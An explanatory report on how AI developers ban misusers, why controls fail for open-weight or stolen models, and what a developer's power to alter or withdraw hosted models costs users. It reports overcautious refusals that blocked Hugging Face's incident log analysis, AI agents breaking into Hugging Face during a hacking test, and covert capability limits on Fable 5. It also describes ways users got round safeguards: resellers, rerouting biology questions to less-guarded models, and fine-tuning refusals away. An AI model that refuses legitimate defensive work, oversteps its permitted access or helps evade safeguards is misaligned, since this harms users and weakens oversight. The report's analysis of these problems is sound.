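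These are one company's allegations against its competitors. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly at the time. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. OpenAI is also a competitor, but its account provides some independent support because it was describing its own systems.

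### Biology research through resellers

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain, in ways that might help it spread and evade the immune system. Such work can be legitimate, but this project was planned for a military research institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it.

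Anthropic banned all the linked accounts that month, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed other AI companies and governments. The platform's operator was back within days. Within weeks, it was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and its customers were still reaching Claude through services with zero data retention. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to models with looser safeguards. Claude wrote much of the code for this change after the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

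The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups. Anthropic knew whom it was looking for and had help from other companies, so a ban should have worked here if bans alone could stop misuse for long.

Anthropic described four other cases without saying how many accounts it closed in total. One researcher, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher used Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers blocked the subject on stronger ones, and the company judged that the weaker models had given limited, mostly clerical help. In another case, a reseller's customer used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, which is likely too little time for any investigation to finish. The classifiers had allowed the request because the project focused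 on weakening a virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the researchers mostly described medical aims.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names, institutions and countries partly because it was unsure of their aims. Withholding these details is fair to the researchers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's account.

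Wider bans would stop a lot of harmless work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It now argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is to vet users before giving them access. The company would then rely less on bans, because it would check people's credentials before they could ask anything dangerous.

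### OpenAI's latest disclosure

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned groups of ChatGPT accounts from Russia and Iran that were supporting covert propaganda. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had closed.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre aimed at Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They recruited local staff who apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the centre published. Losing ChatGPT would therefore not have stopped the centre from publishing.

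The operation also had political effects before the bans. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. After a Polish news report on one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation five on a six-point scale of impact, its highest rating for any campaign it has disrupted.

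The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, and only those outlets can take them down. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the operation had been publishing for over a year when OpenAI announced the bans.

The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that this shortcut helped expose them. The reports were useful but unreliable evidence, because the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

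OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a banned group, probably Russian, that returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. A group that already uses several models can continue with the others after losing access to one.

### What a banned user loses

A ban's effect depends largely on whether the user still needs the model. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, about 4,700 invented characters had talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude was writing the messages live, so closing the studio's Claude accounts would stop them until the studio connected another model.

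A ban had far less effect in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the service's own premises and uses local AI models. Anthropic acknowledges that its ban disrupted the consultant's design work but not the system's deployment.

A weapons group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Banning the group took away help it still needed, although it had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

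Distillation also depends partly on continued access, because a company needs new answers to copy a newer model, as MiniMax's rapid switch shows. Bans can slow a competitor down if they interrupt its supply of answers for long enough, but the interruption can be short, as Alibaba's second pool of accounts shows.

Evading a ban means paying for proxy services, payment cards and false identities, and dealing with criminals. One reseller of cheap Claude access secretly gave customers a different model and stole their login details. These obstacles probably deter a curious amateur more than a state or a large company, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an estimate of how much delay or cost their bans add.

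Banned users can also switch to an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. They then lose only the difference in capability between the hosted model and the best one they can run themselves. Some are well prepared to switch. A Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to write software for attacking air defences, with targets in Taiwan, had already connected the software to a model on an internal network.

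Even when a banned user finds another model, the developer keeps what it learned. It can retrain classifiers on the conversations and warn potential victims, sometimes before any harm occurs, because people use AI to plan. Anthropic closed the account behind about 70 fake news websites before they had gained much of an audience. The evidence can also help other defenders. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. About two-thirds of them had used AI to make tools for attacks. Such a study would be much harder for a model that people run on their own hardware because, as CBS News points out, the developer has less insight into how it is used.

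### The misuse nobody detects

These cases are weak evidence of how much misuse escapes detection. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and new. Many of the people involved had also been careless. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks to disguise their location, but then told Claude which institutions they worked for. Someone who split a project across stolen keys and services with zero data retention, and never explained its purpose, would be much harder to find.

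Claude's self-assessments exposed abuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Even if a company counts the accounts it bans, it can't calculate what share of misusers it has caught unless it knows how many remain.

Outsiders can check parts of the record. Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group, and anyone can read the fake news articles that are still online. The distillation and biology cases are harder to verify because the evidence is mainly in private logs. Anthropic also had reasons to publicise both, since it competes with the companies it accuses of distillation and has been defending its strict biology safeguards.

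## What can still be done once the weights are public?

A developer that has published a model's weights can't ban users or patch the copies they run. It can still ask websites to take the files down, enforce its licence, press the companies that host the model for others, or publish a corrected version. Governments can also restrict exports. These measures can make a model harder to get or run, but they do little to stop someone who already has a copy from keeping it.

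### Taking the files down

Takedown notices did not stop copies of Meta's LLaMA models from spreading in 2023. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February. It offered them only to researchers who applied, under a licence that forbade commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file also share it. Meta sent takedown notices, including one to the code-sharing site GitHub over a program that fetched the files. But a torrent has no central server where the files can be deleted, and the copies kept circulating. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

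LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so the leak did little obvious harm. Meta was also better placed than most open-weight developers would be, because it had never offered the files to the public and could object to every copy outside its approved group. A developer that invites everyone to download a model starts with far more copies in circulation.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot published on 27 July 2026, is harder to pass around. It has 2.8 trillion weights, about 43 times as many as the largest LLaMA. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts the files at roughly 1.4 terabytes. The files fit on an ordinary external hard drive, but running the model takes a server with many specialised chips.

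If Hugging Face deleted K3, people who had not yet downloaded it would have to get it elsewhere. Casper and colleagues accept that ending distribution can make a model much less accessible, but they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. The developer would not know how many copies remained. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. That figure overstates the number of separate copies by an unknown amount, because the same software may download a model repeatedly.

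Kimi K3's release has not shown whether an emergency recall would work. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that a British test found the model's hacking abilities far behind those of the leading models. There has therefore been less reason to try to recall it over hacking risks.

### Enforcing the licence

A licence mainly restrains companies that the developer can identify and take to court. Meta's licences for its later open-weight models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway. A licence does even less to deter someone planning a crime, who already risks a much heavier penalty than a copyright claim.

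Under Moonshot's licence for K3, any company that sells access to language models and has annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (The Indian Express, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*). The requirement does not cover companies that build K3 into a finished product or only relay requests to someone else's servers. Larger firms also have branding obligations.

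These terms protect Moonshot's income and reputation. Moonshot could also use the separate agreements for safety, by requiring hosts to block certain requests, but the reported terms don't include that. Some developers give up even this option, as Z.AI did when it released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model.

### Asking hosts to drop or filter the model

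Few organisations can run a model as large as K3, so the companies that run it for others are a more promising place to intervene. On 26 August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 on their cloud services. According to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026), Moonshot reportedly wanted up to 30% of the revenue.

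A cloud company that hosts K3 has the same powers over its customers that Anthropic has over users of Claude. Those powers could cover a large share of ordinary use. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts.

But every host has to agree to filter, since a blocked user can go to another. Cloud companies also rent out plain servers where customers install their own software, and a customer can run K3 on one without the filter. Filtering by the main hosts would therefore stop casual misuse, but anyone with some money and technical skill could still get around it.

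Governments can also pressure hosts. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Moonshot over its alleged distillation of American models, which the company denies. Sanctions would probably prevent American cloud companies from sharing revenue with Moonshot. But hosts in other countries could keep offering K3, and private copies would still work.

### Why a corrected version does not replace the old one

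Suppose Moonshot discovered that K3 gave useful help with a dangerous task, and published a version without that ability. Users who wanted a safer model would download it, but anyone who wanted the dangerous help would keep the old files, which would still work. By contrast, when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it moved every ChatGPT user to the earlier version, including those who had liked the newer version's flattery.

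Some users want behavior that a developer would consider a fault. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Releasing a safer image generator does not change the copies that people making this material already have.

Honest users may be slow to switch too. Many of them run derivatives, which are published models that somebody has fine-tuned for a particular purpose. Roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face build on Qwen. If Alibaba corrected a fault in Qwen, the owner of each derivative would have to notice, repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test the result. The developer can encourage this with a lower price but can't require it, and a discount won't persuade someone who is keeping an old model for its faults. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October,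 for example, it charged a third less for API access than it had for K3, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026).

### What users can repair themselves

People who run their own copy do not have to wait for the developer to fix it. A hospital that found its downloaded model giving bad advice about one drug could retrain the model, add a filter, or go back to an earlier copy. The developer also could not replace the hospital's working version with a worse one. Outside researchers benefit too. The release of DeepSeek's R1, for example, let them study the safety of a model close to the frontier without asking DeepSeek for access.

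This is real patching, and for some faults it may be faster than waiting for a fix from a company with millions of other customers. It works when whoever runs the model also suffers from the fault, as the hospital does from wrong drug advice. Someone using a model to plan an attack has no reason to make it refuse.

Users who repair a model themselves can also weaken its safety training. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes had this effect, and standard tests often missed the change. The hospital could fix the drug advice and unknowingly make the model more willing to answer other questions that it should refuse. It would also need staff who can retrain a model and, for K3, the servers.

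### Export controls

Export controls come too late for weights that people in other countries have already downloaded. The Biden administration allowed for this in its January 2025 controls on model weights, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations but exempted open-weight models (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*).

It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Guarding a model does little good when a better one is free to download. But each stronger open-weight release, by any company in any country, could exempt more closed models from the controls. In June 2026 Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that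 the Trump administration was not enforcing these rules.

The Trump administration initially opposed restrictions on open weights. In August 2025, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the US was against export controls on them (Export Compliance Daily, *White House Official*, 2025). The administration has since tightened controls on computing power, which it can still withhold and which Chinese companies need to train their next models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

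Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, certain data centres outside China need a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips never leave the country where they were installed. Operators already providing these services have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia the week the government announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, although the company has not confirmed this publicly.

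The rule may delay future models considerably. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing power. A source told Reuters that Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which had been due in November, could slip into 2027. Chips from China's Huawei may fill part of the gap by then.

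None of this affects copies of K3 already in circulation. Scarce computing power may even make publishing weights more attractive. Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it could not meet demand. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own computers.

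China could also stop future releases. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports that Chinese officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls, possibly including limits on sending weights abroad. In October, after Beijing had proposed new controls, Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* judged that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply but was not doing so. Neither government can retrieve the copies that people abroad have already saved.

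### Testing the model as an attacker would

Because these measures do not affect existing copies, most of the protection has to come before release. A developer of a hosted model can test it with its safeguards in place, since that is how people will use it. A developer that plans to publish weights has to assume that somebody will train the refusals out of the model, and has to assess how dangerous it would be without them.

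OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. Acting as attackers, its researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with models that people could already use. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that OpenAI published the weights after concluding that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed.

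The assumption of hostile fine-tuning was realistic. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release, according to the same article. If OpenAI had tested only the model as published, it would have tested a version that a determined misuser would never run.

The comparison with existing models is harder to defend as a permanent rule. If each developer may publish anything slightly more dangerous than the last release, small steps can add up to a large increase in risk without any company breaking the rule. Özcan and colleagues call the standard a moving target and object that OpenAI applied its own framework with no outside oversight. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

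A worst-case test also goes out of date. OpenAI's researchers could test gpt-oss only with the training methods and tools that existed in 2025, while an attacker in 2027 can apply newer ones to the same weights. OpenAI can repeat its tests, but it can't withdraw the model if the results are bad.

Regulators have so far mostly encouraged such precautions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, the Code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

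### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it processes trillions of words and word fragments. If the developer removes the most dangerous documents beforehand, the model never learns their contents. This protects open-weight models better than training them to refuse, because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights. An attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the filtered model.

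Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. That is fair for filters that run alongside a model and for many trained refusals, but too strong for the filtering of training data, because it leaves no safeguard for the user to switch off.

The results so far are encouraging for some subjects. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons. One method used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. The effects of filtering seem to last best when it removes a whole area of science or engineering. Filtering has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness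 to answer harmful requests.

Casper and colleagues report that researchers found data filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, which suggests that the details of the method matter a great deal. It is hard to know which details, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it.

Filtering training data may be poorly suited to cybersecurity. Attacking and defending a network take largely the same knowledge, so a model that lacks it might be useless for defense. A model might also work out dangerous facts from the harmless documents left in its training data. And filtering does not stop a user from giving the model a dangerous document and asking for an explanation.

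A filter that lets too much through is expensive to correct, because the developer may discover the problem only at the end of a long training run and may then have to train the model again from the beginning. If the developer has already published the weights, misusers can ignore the corrected version and keep using the original.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make the weights harder to alter for harmful purposes. Some methods train a model so that later attempts to teach it dangerous skills work slowly or damage its other abilities. Others try to make a finished model "unlearn" particular knowledge. Özcan and colleagues note that researchers have criticised such techniques for weakening useful abilities or failing to withstand attack, but think it is too early to dismiss them.

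Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical method can at most make removing them burdensome. That is a reasonable goal, but with an open-weight model, one skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version. Everyone else then only has to download it, and Hugging Face already hosts thousands of altered models without their original safeguards.

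Researchers also can't easily tell how much harder any method makes tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) argues that they have tested their defences against different attacks and scored them in different ways, so nobody can compare the results fairly. It offers a common set of tests, which cover both deliberate attacks and ordinary fine-tuning by people who mean no harm, and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with special defences. Until developers adopt something like this, buyers and regulators can learn little from a claim that a model "resists tampering".

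Some protection has to come from outside AI. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, whichever model helped the customer design it. Power grid operators can strengthen their defences against hackers. Özcan and colleagues recommend both kinds of measure. These measures do not depend on controlling the model, so they work against people who have the weights, even if they have removed every safeguard.

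### When someone steals a hosted model's weights

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose control of them. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic faced significant risks from state-sponsored hackers. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI developers. Roughly, level 3 should keep out organised criminals and many insiders, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to withstand attacks by capable states.

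Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

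The developer's patches would not reach a stolen copy of the model. A thief might keep the weights secret, since a government that had stolen a leading model would lose its advantage by publishing it. Secrecy would limit the number of people who could misuse the model, but it would also make the theft harder to notice, and the developer could not ask hosts to remove a copy it did not know existed.

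A stolen model could be more dangerous than one a developer had prepared for release. A thief who took only Fable 5's weights, for example, would leave its classifiers behind. Filtering the training data would still give some protection, because the filtered knowledge would be missing from every copy. But a company that wants to sell advanced help with biology or cybersecurity to vetted customers has a strong reason to leave that knowledge in.

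## What does a developer's power to change or withdraw a model cost its users?

Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using the same version for as long as they have a machine to run it on. The developer of a hosted model, however, can weaken its answers without telling users, block a request when they most need help, or stop serving them altogether. It does this with the same controls it uses to fix faults, and users often cannot tell whether it acted for safety or business reasons.

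### Changes that users cannot see

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it openly sent flagged biology and cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. Fable 5 still answered requests about building advanced AI systems, but Anthropic deliberately limited the quality of those answers and showed users no notice. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the company disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

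AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access to leading models for his work in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same.

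A hidden limit can do more harm than a refusal. A researcher who gets a refusal can look for help elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer may conclude that the idea does not work. The harm also extends beyond the 0.03%, because any AI researcher who got a disappointing answer had reason to wonder whether Anthropic had made it worse on purpose.

Anthropic argued that the restriction avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". That explains the restriction but not the secrecy. Secrecy does have one advantage, since a rule-breaker who sees a block knows to rephrase the request or switch models, as Zhipu did when Fable 5's safeguards spoiled its distillation. But it also hid the limit from honest researchers. The day after launch, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the limits visible. It also warned that users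 might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Even the switches that Anthropic announced caused trouble for professional evaluators. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Through the API, a flagged prompt got a refusal unless the customer had turned on the option to retry it with Opus 4.8.

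The testing company Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on its overall index when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th. An office using Fable 5 for general work would hardly have noticed the safeguards, but a biologist would have found it much weaker than the headline score suggested.

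The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it did not want to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Those records help Anthropic find misuse, so in this case the monitoring behind its safeguards made the model harder for outsiders to check.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* also calls any score measured with the classifiers a "moving target", because Anthropic can adjust them at any time. By mid-August, Anthropic had added a stricter cyber classifier and loosened its biology classifier, so scores from June no longer applied to the product it was selling under the same name.

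Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) had documented this kind of drift three years earlier in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. A person could easily delete those marks, but software that ran the answers automatically would have failed. An update can therefore break a customer's product without making the model less capable.

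Hosted models still change in ways that can make research hard to repeat. Kirgis and colleagues saw an API endpoint's behaviour reverse within two months. A scientist who publishes a result about a hosted model may be unable to repeat it, and nobody else can then check whether the original was right. Open weights make results easier to repeat, though they do not guarantee identical answers. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion piece, notes that a downloaded model's output still depends on the software that runs it, its settings, and any compression of the weights. However, whoever runs the model decides when to change these.

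### A refusal in the middle of an attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff had to work through more than 17,000 recorded events quickly to find out what the agents had done. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI models to reconstruct the timeline, trace which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. To do this, staff had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests.

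The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own servers and finished an analysis in hours that would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

Hugging Face did not name the providers, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* and CBS News both identify the models as Claude Opus and Fable. If they are right, the block was an error by Anthropic's own standards, since the company lists log analysis as a benign use. Anthropic's wide safety margin makes such errors likely. Fable 5 had returned only about two weeks earlier with a new classifier that flagged harmless work more often, although it is unclear whether the old one would have allowed the logs.

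The attacker had faced fewer restrictions than the victim. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the break-in happened during an internal test of its models' hacking abilities, for which it had reduced their refusals. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders in the middle of an incident need tools that will examine malicious code without flagging their accounts. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, also quotes David Sacks, who concluded that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security".

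Delangue's business depends on open models, and he has opposed restrictions on them before. His company, Hugging Face, was more cautious in its written account, which says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do this at short notice. A hospital or small business might have had neither the hardware nor the staff to run a large model, so the same refusal could have delayed its response by days.

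OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders more help from its models, and encouraged others to apply. An exception for a known defender was sensible, but this one came after the logs had been analysed with another company's model.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* attributes the refusal to the providers' inability to confirm who was asking or where the logs came from, since the hosted models were able to read the logs. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for controlled data sharing, proposes that customers attach verifiable evidence of their identity, the source of their data and their purpose. The provider could then allow one narrow task without lowering its safeguards for everyone.

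Such evidence would have to remain reliable during an attack. The intruders at Hugging Face had stolen credentials for its cloud systems, and someone with those credentials might be able to pass as the company's security team. The state-backed hackers whom Anthropic caught in September 2025 had falsely told Claude that they were testing defences. A provider would therefore do better to verify defenders in advance and agree on a way to reach them that does not depend on systems an attacker might compromise.

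### When a supplier walks away

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had bought two weeks earlier for $60 billion. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* set the end date at 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would get no new models before then.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken its contract after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now both belonged to SpaceX. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that Musk's admission concerned distillation, so OpenAI had better evidence than most companies that make such accusations. But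 SpaceX also competes with OpenAI through Grok, and Musk had recently lost a lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's security concerns and commercial interests both favoured pulling its models, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the decision.

OpenAI was also under pressure to decide early, because the contract allowed it to cancel only within a limited period after Cursor changed hands. If OpenAI had waited past that period to see how SpaceX behaved, it would have lost the right to cancel.

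The developers who used Cursor had done nothing to cause the dispute. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports his estimate that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Developers could also have kept using the models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly for an API key or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor.

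The cut-off never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, would carry the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra model that OpenAI had planned to withhold. OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams and said the deal included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs.

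The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* adds that OpenAI has not explained its change of mind or said what the new protections are. The outcome suggests that a threat to withdraw a model can be a bargaining tool. Cursor's users kept their access, but for three months they had to plan for the possibility of losing it.

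European law offers little help in such a case. Since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers change providers on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that these rules protect customers who want to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. It is also unsettled whether API access to a model counts as a cloud service under the rules.

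### When a government ends the supply

Cursor had eleven weeks' notice, whereas Anthropic had about 90 minutes to obey the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No contract with Anthropic could have protected foreign customers from the order. Access came back within three weeks, but foreign hospitals and banks had now seen an American model disappear overnight for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

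It is hard to say how much the June suspension changed foreign governments' plans, because many had already started to reduce their dependence. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes "AI sovereignty", a country's control over how AI is built and used within its borders, as a once-niche concern that is now a widely shared priority. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, summarises an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models. Of the 40 whose makers disclose how they built them, 23 rely at least partly on an existing open-weight model, whose weights a country can hold itself.

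Choosing open-weight models brings another dependence, since the strongest ones come from China, as the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* observes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would only replace one dependency with another if it adopted them uncritically. Lawfare compares them to the subsidised telephone networks that Chinese companies built in poorer countries. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power.

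The comparison is useful but makes the risk sound more sudden than it is. CNAS thought Beijing's draft export controls might signal a turn away from open weights. If that happened, a country that relied on Chinese models would keep the ones it had but gradually fall behind, which is easier to prepare for than a sudden suspension.

Foreign users of hosted models also depend on American courts. In January 2026, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. Amodei has acknowledged that open weights "give customers greater control", according to The Indian Express.

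### Which remedies slow the developer down?

Most protections for users require money or effort from the developer but leave it able to act quickly. A protection weakens that ability if it makes the developer wait or gives customers a working copy that the developer cannot switch off.

A developer can still update the classifiers and account checks around a pinned version, so pinning leaves most patches available. But if the fault is in the weights, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy, an unconditional promise not to change them would stop the developer from correcting it. A pin therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and customers should know about it.

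Pins also delay disruption but don't prevent it. When GPT-5 mini closes on 11 December 2026, customers who switch to the model OpenAI recommends will pay four times as much for input text and two and a half times as much for output, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A cheaper replacement may be good enough for simple tasks, but customers will have to test it. Some will also have to change their software, because the new models reject a setting that the old ones accepted.

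Requests to OpenAI's retired models return an error, which is disruptive but hard to miss. Google instead planned to redirect requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer models from 1 December. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) notes that customers' software would keep working but that answers, speed and cost would change. A customer who missed the announcement could therefore be using a different model without knowing it. Naming the model in every answer would solve this at almost no cost.

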